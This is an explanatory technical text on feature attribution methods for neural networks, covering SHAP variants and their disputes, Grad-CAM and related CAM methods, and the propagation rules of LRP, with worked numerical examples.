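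DeepSHAP can be wrong even for a single ReLU, although Sarpong and Commey call it exact for linear layers followed by ReLUs when there is a single baseline. For example, ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 2) is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 only when both inputs are present, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. DeepSHAP instead gives them scores of 1/3 and 2/3, because x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 2 to the increase of 3 inside the ReLU. These scores add up to the right total, but the division is wrong because DeepSHAP treats the ReLU as a straight line between its values at the baseline and the input, ignoring the threshold.

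GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines. It repeatedly draws a baseline x′ from the data and a random point on the straight line from x′ to the input x. At each point, it multiplies each partial derivative by xi − xi′, then averages the results over all draws. With the single baseline (0, 0, 0), the attributions in the running example are again 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

Integrated gradients does not always agree with Shapley values. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.5 each, while integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that increase together continuously, and x1 receives more credit along that path because it is squared. The ordinary Shapley value treats each input as either absent (0) or present (1), so squaring x1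 makes no difference.

The name SHAP therefore covers quite different calculations. Deng and colleagues classify Shapley values with the methods that mask inputs, and DeepSHAP with LRP among the methods that pass scores back through the layers.

### The players in an image or a text

The formula doesn't specify what a player is, so in an image it could be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel. KernelSHAP can use the same superpixels as LIME, since it needs only a rule for turning a mask into an input. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP score every colour channel of every pixel separately.

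Lundberg and Lee used single pixels as players in an experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and KernelSHAP used 50,000 samples. To improve LIME's performance, they changed it to score single pixels too. They then took images of an 8 and masked the 20% of pixels whose removal, according to each method, would do most to make the network classify the image as a 3. Over 20 images, the log odds shifted further towards a 3 with the methods that estimated Shapley values better. Single pixels are more manageable in MNIST, where the digits are centred on a black background, than in photographs, where one pixel rarely affects the output.

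The choice of players affects the scores even if the model and the baseline stay the same. In the product x1x2x3, each input gets 1/3 when it is its own player. If we merge x2 and x3 into one player, x1 gets 1/2. A region's score from a superpixel game can therefore differ from the sum of its pixels' scores, and redrawing one region's outline can change the scores of other regions.

For text, the players are usually words or tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Deng and colleagues list large language models among the systems that people now explain with attribution methods. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for Shapley values. One order of arrival for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,000 runs of the model, and a good estimate needs many orders. Treating sentences or paragraphs as the players takes fewer runs but gives no scores for single words.

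### What it means for an input to be absent

The most literal way to remove an input is to retrain the model without it. Lipovetsky and Conklin's method did this, but it needs a new model for every set of inputs. SHAP keeps the trained model, so it has to replace the missing values. The three common ways to replace them each define a different game.

| Version | Value of a set S |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The output when the inputs outside S take the values of one reference input |
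| Marginal | The average output when the inputs outside S take values from random cases in the data |
| Conditional | The average output over cases whose inputs in S match the actual ones |

In both the marginal and conditional versions, the scores add up to the output minus the average output. Aas and colleagues give the example of a driver's predicted crash risk, where the scores explain the difference between that risk and the average for all licensed drivers. The two versions give the same scores if the features are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

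The model f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores its second input. Suppose x2 is always an exact copy of x1 and both are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0. For the input (1, 1), the two games are as follows.

| Inputs present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are (1, 0) and the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5). They differ because of the case where only x2 is present. In that case, the marginal version draws x1 at random, which gives an average of 0, while the conditional version sets x1 to 1 because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. In this example, a fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores as the marginal version.

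Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue for the marginal version. They consider it clearly wrong to credit an input that the model ignores. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because x2 is not a dummy in the conditional game, where its presence changes the average. Their general argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they measure. To find the effect of an input, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the others as they are. In causal inference this is called an intervention, and its effect is calculated with the marginal average. Observing x2 = 1 is different, because it also provides information about x1.

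Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the right definition and that attempts to "improve" it were mistaken. They note that the tree method in the SHAP software later changed accordingly. TreeSHAP now offers a choice between the marginal version and one that estimates conditional averages from the paths of training cases through the trees.

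Aas and colleagues instead favour the conditional average. They argue that the value of a set should be the best guess of the model's output given only the inputs in that set. The conditional average is the best guess in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error. The marginal version also runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as (1, −1) in the example with the copy.

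A second model, 6·x1 − 5·x2, shows why such combinations matter. It has the same output as x1 on every real case, because x2 is a copy of x1. Its marginal scores at (1, 1) are 6 and −5, while its conditional scores are still 0.5 and 0.5. Someone looking for hidden faults in the model would want to know about the 6 and the −5, because they would matter as soon as the two inputs differed, but they might seem bizarre to someone asking what the model's outputs depend on in the existing data.

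Each side has also run experiments, but each assumed its own definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The marginal version had smaller errors on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. For a linear model, though, that formula gives the exact marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version's only errors came from sampling. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as correct and compared various estimates with them. In a simulation with ten skewed and dependent features, the average error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for their best method. That method gives more weight to training cases that resemble the input when at most three features are known, and assumes a normal distribution when more are known. The results show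 that KernelSHAP estimates conditional values badly when features are dependent, which matters only to someone who wants conditional values.

The choice can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, then added up the scores within 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that increased the predicted risk of default most under their method reduced it most under KernelSHAP.

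*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another game, which needs a causal diagram of the features. Setting one feature also changes the features it causes, and the score includes these indirect effects. In the copy example, if x1 causes x2, setting x2 does not change x1, and the scores are (1, 0). If x2 causes x1, the scores are (0.5, 0.5). These scores are closer to what people often want to know, but the right diagram is seldom available.

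Using data as the reference also means that equal input values can get different scores. For the model x1 + x2 and the input (2, 2), the two scores differ if x1 and x2 have different averages in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, since the model treats its inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average should score more because it moves the output further from the average output.

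### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley scores even when they are calculated exactly. They compare the scores with logic-based explanations. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

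*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one, and others in which a relevant input scores zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a small decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs, in which the only irrelevant input receives the largest absolute score.

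The 2024 journal version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, describes a college's model for predicting how many extracurricular activities a student has. The model always predicts 1 for honours students. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes and 0 for everyone in the humanities or sciences. For an honours student of science from an urban home, only honours status is relevant, because it guarantees the prediction of 1 by itself. But if all 12 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban home and −1/2 for the field of study.

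The zero is an average of negative and positive contributions that happen to cancel exactly. Learning the honours status lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1 if nothing else is known, but raises it from 1/2 to 1 if the student is already known to study science.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that an irrelevant feature should score zero on any sensible measure of importance, even if relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They support this with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that they receive a different class. They prove that the smallest set of changes that alters the class never includes an irrelevant feature. They also extend the counterexamples to features and classes with more than two values.

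The college example is weaker than it looks, because the scores explain why the prediction is 5/12 below the average, and the field of study does affect that average. If the output is instead coded as 1 when the model predicts one activity and 0 otherwise, the scores become 1/2 for honours status and 0 for the other two features. This recoding doesn't help with the yes-or-no examples, whose outputs are already 0 or 1. In those, an irrelevant feature gets credit for its effect on the average when the relevant features are absent, so a reader who takes a high score to mean that the feature was needed for the decision will be misled.

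The critics have since become less opposed to Shapley values themselves. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the problem is how SHAP defines the game, and they propose a new definition that keeps the Shapley formula. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists other proposed replacements, including indices that political scientists use to measure voters' power.

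### Summaries of a whole model

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) presents global summaries as one benefit of local scores. The usual summary, the average absolute SHAP score, measures how much a feature changes the output, whether or not that improves accuracy.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Explanations) applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy. In SAGE, the value of a set S is the negative of the model's average loss (its prediction error) over a dataset when only the features in S are available. To calculate this, SAGE averages the model's output over values for the missing features, compares the result with the true answer and repeats this across the dataset. The features' scores add up to the total reduction in loss that they provide.

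Suppose the true answer is always x1, but a model predicts x1 + x2, where x2 is pure noise. The two features are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average absolute SHAP scores are equal because the model relies on both equally. With squared error as the loss, the SAGE scores are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, because using x2 makes the predictions worse.

A SAGE score still does not reliably show which features to keep when building a new model. It averages a feature's contribution over all sets of other features, but the builder needs to know its contribution to the particular set that will remain. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a good choice of features.

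## How Grad-CAM locates image regions

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) scores regions of an image using the coarse grid of positions in the late layers of many image networks. It does not mask any regions, and it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for certain networks.

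### Feature maps

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image with small filters. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position of its input. The resulting grid of values, usually passed through a ReLU, is called a feature map. A high value in a map from an early layer might indicate an edge at that position, while a high value in one from a later layer might indicate an ear or a wheel. Between groups of layers, pooling steps shrink these maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block.

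VGG-16 is an older CNN used in many studies of explanation methods. Four pooling steps reduce its 224 by 224 input to a grid of 14 by 14 cells at the last convolutional layer, which has 512 feature maps. The cells keep the layout of the image, so the top left cell responds mainly to the top left of the picture. The fully connected layers that follow don't keep this layout, because each of their neurons combines values from all positions.

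Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM as the best compromise between position and content. When they applied the method to earlier layers, it became progressively worse at locating a cat.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). It requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Let Ak(i, j) be the value of map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions and wk the weight of map k for the class. Ignoring a constant term, the class score is

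S = Σk wk · [ (1/Z) · Σij Ak(i, j) ]

Swapping the two sums gives

S = (1/Z) · Σij [ Σk wk · Ak(i, j) ]

The expression in brackets has one value for each position, and these values form the class activation map. Their average equals the class score.

Many networks did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of several and retrained them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of wrong top predictions rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for the older AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The explanation also describes the retrained network, which may not work in the same way as the original.

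Grad-CAM avoids retraining by using gradients in place of the weights wk:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a target score y.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer's feature maps.
3. Average the gradient over each map to get the map's weight: αk = (1/Z) · Σij ∂y/∂Ak(i, j).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU( Σk αk · Ak(i, j) ).
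5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and rescale the values for display.

Suppose a network of the kind CAM requires has two feature maps of two cells each, (4, 0) and (0, 2), with final weights of 1 and −1. The maps average 2 and 1, so the class score is 2 − 1 = 1. The CAM map is (4, −2), which also averages 1. For Grad-CAM, the gradient is 0.5 throughout the first map and −0.5 throughout the second, so the weighted sum is (2, −1), which is the CAM map divided by the number of cells. The ReLU then turns it into (2, 0).

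Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. Removing it raised the error in an object localization test from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also reversed the signs of the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class.

Grad-CAM can use any differentiable output as its target, not only a class score. The researchers asked a network that answers questions about pictures for the colour of a fire hydrant, and used Grad-CAM to explain several possible answers. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

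### Limits of a 14 by 14 map

In VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces 196 scores for an image of 50,176 pixels. Each cell's score also depends on a much larger patch than the 16 by 16 pixels the cell covers in the heatmap, because every layer of filters widens the area that affects a value. Grad-CAM has no rule for dividing a cell's score among the pixels in that patch. Interpolation only smooths the grid, so the colour at a pixel does not measure that pixel's contribution.

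Grad-CAM therefore lacks completeness at the pixel level. The finished map is also incomplete at the cell level, because the ReLU removes negative scores. In the example above, the final scores add up to 2, but the class score is 1. Sarpong and Commey include CAM-style methods in their survey of additive attribution, but "additive" describes CAM's original map better than a finished Grad-CAM heatmap.

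The coarse grid also affects what the map can locate. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects. The network missed the thin frames of bicycles, possibly because of the maps' low resolution. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 grid, with a modified version that has a 14 by 14 grid. The modified version located objects better, with an error of 56.4% against 60.1%, although it was worse at naming them. Some later methods get finer maps by using earlier layers.

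Rescaling hides how strong the evidence for a class is, because even a weak map gets a bright peak. Selvaraju and colleagues added noise to a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10^−20, but the Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a convincing heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network assigns that class a high probability.

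### A fault in the averaging step and HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients can remove information about position. Suppose the only feature map has the values (1, 1) and the gradients (1, −1). The gradients average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0 and the heatmap is empty.

Draelos and Carin identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

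H(i, j) = Σk Ak(i, j) · ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

| Feature map | Gradients | Grad-CAM before ReLU | HiResCAM before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |

If the score is a weighted sum of the two cells, the first row describes a network where one cell raises the score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. HiResCAM recovers both effects. In the second row, Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally, although the second lowers the score.

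Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for CNNs in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of all the feature-map values plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so each cell of the HiResCAM map is its location's contribution to that sum, and before the ReLU the cells add up to the class score minus the constant.

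In networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, such as ResNets, all the gradients within a map are equal, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks that don't end in a single fully connected layer, such as VGG-16, which has several. The guarantee therefore gives HiResCAM an advantage over Grad-CAM only in a fairly narrow group of networks. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to remove the average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Even in these modified networks, the guarantee applies to cells in the last convolutional layer, not to individual pixels.

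On PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the distance between HiResCAM's map and the locations the network used was always 0, as the proof implies. Grad-CAM's average distance on the modified ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so the averaging fault also occurs outside contrived examples.

Grad-CAM's maps often looked better than HiResCAM's, although they were less accurate. Crowdworkers compared the two methods on 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the true outlines of objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the modified ResNet).

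Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap should never count as evidence of a correct explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, as if the network had used them to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 map can locate a cat, but it cannot show whether the network relied on the stripes or the ears. Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by combining the map with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient saliency map. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation passes back only positive gradients, and only where the neuron was active. Used alone, it produces a sharp image of edges and textures, but the image is almost the same for every class.

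Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the output of guided backpropagation. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog beside it. The Grad-CAM map selects the region, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it. Because that detail hardly depends on the class, it is weak evidence about which parts of the cat mattered for "tiger cat" in particular. Draelos and Carin point out that Guided Grad-CAM, unlike Grad-CAM, can still produce convincing pictures when a network's weights are random.

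### Experiments in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. A prediction counted as correct if both the label and the box were right for the network's first guess (top-1 error) or for any of its first five (top-5 error).

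| Method on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, retrained network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Gradient saliency map | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM localised objects slightly better than CAM when scored on the network's first guess, and slightly worse when scored on its first five. CAM's slightly worse result on the first guess may be due to its less accurate network, because a wrong label also counts as a localisation error. Grad-CAM's clearer advantage is that it does not require changes to the network.

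The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object. The researchers made it harder by testing maps for the network's five most likely classes and crediting a method when its weak map correctly indicated that an object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities backwards through the network. Like the box test, the pointing game rewards maps that land on objects, whether or not the network used those objects.

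In the first of two crowdworker studies using Guided Grad-CAM, 43 workers saw visualisations of one class from pictures containing two kinds of object and had to identify the class. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but many of its visualisations were still hard to interpret.

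In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so the workers could identify the better network from either kind of explanation.

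Only one of these experiments directly measured faithfulness. The researchers covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed and compared the results with each method's map. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. CAM scored 0.208, c-MWP 0.220 and guided backpropagation 0.168. Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods, but its correlation was still weak.

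The paper also describes using Grad-CAM to find bias in training data. The researchers trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps didn't show which property of a face mattered, so the researchers had to suspect gender themselves and check the training data, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set, and in example images its maps covered white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

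### Other ways to set the weights

Several later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but calculate the weights differently. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues designed *Grad-CAM++* (2017) mainly for pictures with several objects of the same class. In their illustration, three feature maps each detect an object, in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells respectively, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller detections appear fainter in the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and gives each positive one its own coefficient, which is meant to even out the weights.

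Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that the usual formula for the coefficient of a cell simplifies to

1 / (2 + the sum of the map's values × the gradient at the cell)

With the numbers in the illustration, this gives the three maps weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are closer together. In a real VGG-16, however, the second term is usually tiny. For one image, most coefficients lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and 10,000 further images showed the same pattern. If every coefficient is about 1/2, the weights in the illustration return to the ratio of 15 to 4 to 2.

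Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed, and that removing them explains most of its better results. They also find errors in the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ formula, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps. The formula can produce absurd coefficients when its denominator is close to zero; the most extreme they saw was about −1.4 million.

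*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the areas where the map is active remain visible. The map's weight depends on the class score the network gives this masked image. Wang and colleagues were concerned that gradients can vanish and that a large gradient need not mean a large effect. In one example with three feature maps, the map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when only its region was visible.

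Score-CAM did well in a test on 2,000 ImageNet pictures that kept only the half of the pixels each method scored highest. The class score fell by 31.5% on average, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. But the test may favour Score-CAM, which chooses its weights in a similar way, by masking the image and measuring the class score. Score-CAM is also much slower because it needs 512 masked images for VGG-16's last convolutional layer. A softmax makes all its weights positive, so even a map whose region lowers the class score adds to the heatmap.

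*Ablation-CAM*, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), also works without gradients, but it removes feature maps instead of masking the image. It sets one map to zero, runs the rest of the network again and bases the map's weight on the drop in the class score.

| Method | What determines a feature map's weight | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | The network's own final weight for the class | One run, but often retraining |
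| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | One run and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted sum of the positive gradients | One run and one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | The class score when only the map's region is visible | One run per map |
| Ablation-CAM | The drop in the class score without the map | One partial run per map |

None of these changes fixes the averaging fault. A method with a single weight per map can only multiply both cells of the map (1, 1) by the same number, so it cannot show that one cell raised the score and the other lowered it. In that example, Ablation-CAM would also produce an empty heatmap if the score were the weighted sum, because removing the whole map would leave the score at 0. Grad-CAM++ would ignore the negative gradient and highlight both cells.

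### Vision transformers and medical images

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, programmers usually arrange the patch tokens back into a grid and treat the numbers at each position in the lists as one feature map.

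*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) explains that even the original CAM formula works without retraining on transformers that average their patch tokens before a final linear layer. Many other transformers compute their prediction from an extra class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The last layer's output patch tokens then don't affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network.

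*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six points within a transformer layer that could supply the values. A common choice, also used in a popular software library, is the tokens just before attention. Later points include more information from other patches, so a cell's position in the grid is a less reliable guide to where its information came from. The choice can change the heatmap considerably, yet most of the 175 papers in the audit did not fully explain how they had adapted the method. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" for a transformer may therefore have used different calculations.

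Grad-CAM can still do well on these models. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from highest to lowest score and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area means the method found the important patches sooner.

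| Order of removal | Patches hidden from attention | Patches painted black |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.358 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.355 |

Grad-CAM tied for first when Poolpol and colleagues hid patches from the attention mechanism, while HiResCAM, whose guarantee doesn't cover transformers, was clearly worse. When they blacked out the patches instead, the methods performed about the same as random removal, probably because the altered scans were so unlike the training data. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its area from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its advantage came from distinguishing between classes. The comparison used a single model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

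## How LRP passes relevance back to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues until it reaches the input. Every pixel gets its own score, so the heatmap has the full resolution of the image. LRP doesn't mask any of the input and needs only one run of the network and one backward pass. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier that counts local patterns.

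### The conservation principle

The amount a neuron receives is its relevance. The conservation principle requires the total relevance to be the same in every layer:

F(x) = Σ relevance in the last hidden layer = ... = Σ relevance of the pixels

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares LRP's conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction also flows out of it. The pixel scores add up to the output, so LRP satisfies completeness for a baseline whose output is zero.

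Bach and colleagues apply the principle to each neuron separately. Let Rk be the relevance of neuron k and Rj←k the part of it that goes to neuron j in the layer below. The parts that leave neuron k must add up to Rk, and the relevance of neuron j is the sum of the parts it receives.

Many ways of dividing relevance meet these conditions, and some are useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier in which each input's share of the relevance is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. The total is right, but every score has the same sign as the output, so an input that lowered the output appears to have raised it. Because conservation doesn't determine the scores, LRP is a family of methods, and the user has to choose a propagation rule.

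### Four rules on a small network

The basic rule (LRP-0) divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If neuron j has output aj and its connection to neuron k has weight wjk, it contributes zjk = aj·wjk to neuron k. The total, zk, is the sum of all contributions to neuron k plus that neuron's bias, a constant learned in training.

Rj←k = Rk · zjk / zk

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases shows how it works:

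h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), F = h1 + 2·h2

For the input (2, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the output is 5. The output's relevance of 5 splits into 3 for h1 and 2 for h2. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h1, so they receive relevance of 2 and 1 from it. They contributed 2 and −1 to h2, which add up to 1, so dividing h2's relevance of 2 in the same proportions gives them 4 and −2.

| Hidden unit | Relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
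|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The unit h2 passes on 4 and −2, although its relevance is only 2. This happens whenever contributions nearly cancel. For the input (2, 1.9), h2 has a relevance of only 0.2 but passes on 4 and −3.8. In a deep network, many such pairs of large opposite amounts make the heatmap noisy.

The epsilon rule reduces this effect by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

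Rj←k = Rk · zjk / (zk + ε·sign(zk))

Neurons whose incoming contributions nearly cancel lose the most relevance. With ε = 1 in the hidden layer of the example, h1 passes on three quarters of its relevance and h2 only half. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a larger ε leaves relevance only on the stronger connections. Because ε absorbs relevance, the scores no longer add up to the output. Biases also absorb some, which is why *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes LRP scores as an approximate decomposition of the output.

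The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With wjk⁺ for the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

Rj←k = Rk · aj·(wjk + γ·wjk⁺) / Σi ai·(wik + γ·wik⁺)

At γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less and less, and in the limit they disappear. The result is the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺ rule:

Rj←k = Rk · aj·wjk⁺ / Σi ai·wik⁺

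In the example, h1 still passes on 2 and 1, but h2 now gives all of its 2 to x1.

| Rule in the hidden layer | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The basic and positive-only rules both conserve relevance, but the basic rule gives x2 a negative score, meaning that it lowered the output, while the positive-only rule gives it a positive score. Under the gamma rule, the sign changes at γ = 0.5. Each sign has some basis, because raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 6 to 5 if x1 is 2 but raises it from 0 to 1 if x1 is 0. The Shapley value averages these two effects to 0. The positive-only rule gives x2 a positive score because it ignores the connection through which x2 lowered h2, not because it weighs the two cases.

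Bach and colleagues also proposed an alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user set how much each counts. The positive-only rule is the special case that ignores negative contributions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a version with some negative relevance worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, while the positive-only version was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

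### Why different layers get different rules

LRP users commonly combine several rules in one network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels near the input. Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) followed the same order in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, for a model that diagnoses types of leukaemia from many images of a patient's blood cells. They applied epsilon to the parts that weigh the cells and make the diagnosis, gamma to the part that extracts features from each cell, and the pixel rule to the first layer.

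Pixels need their own rule because the other rules give a score of zero to any input whose value is zero. Black digits on a white background, or the reverse, would then have evidence only in the strokes or only in the background. Yet a handwritten 1 is a 1 partly because it lacks the horizontal bar of a 7. The pixel rule, called the box rule or z^B, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h. It replaces the contribution of pixel i to neuron j with

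wij·xi − wij⁺·l − wij⁻·h

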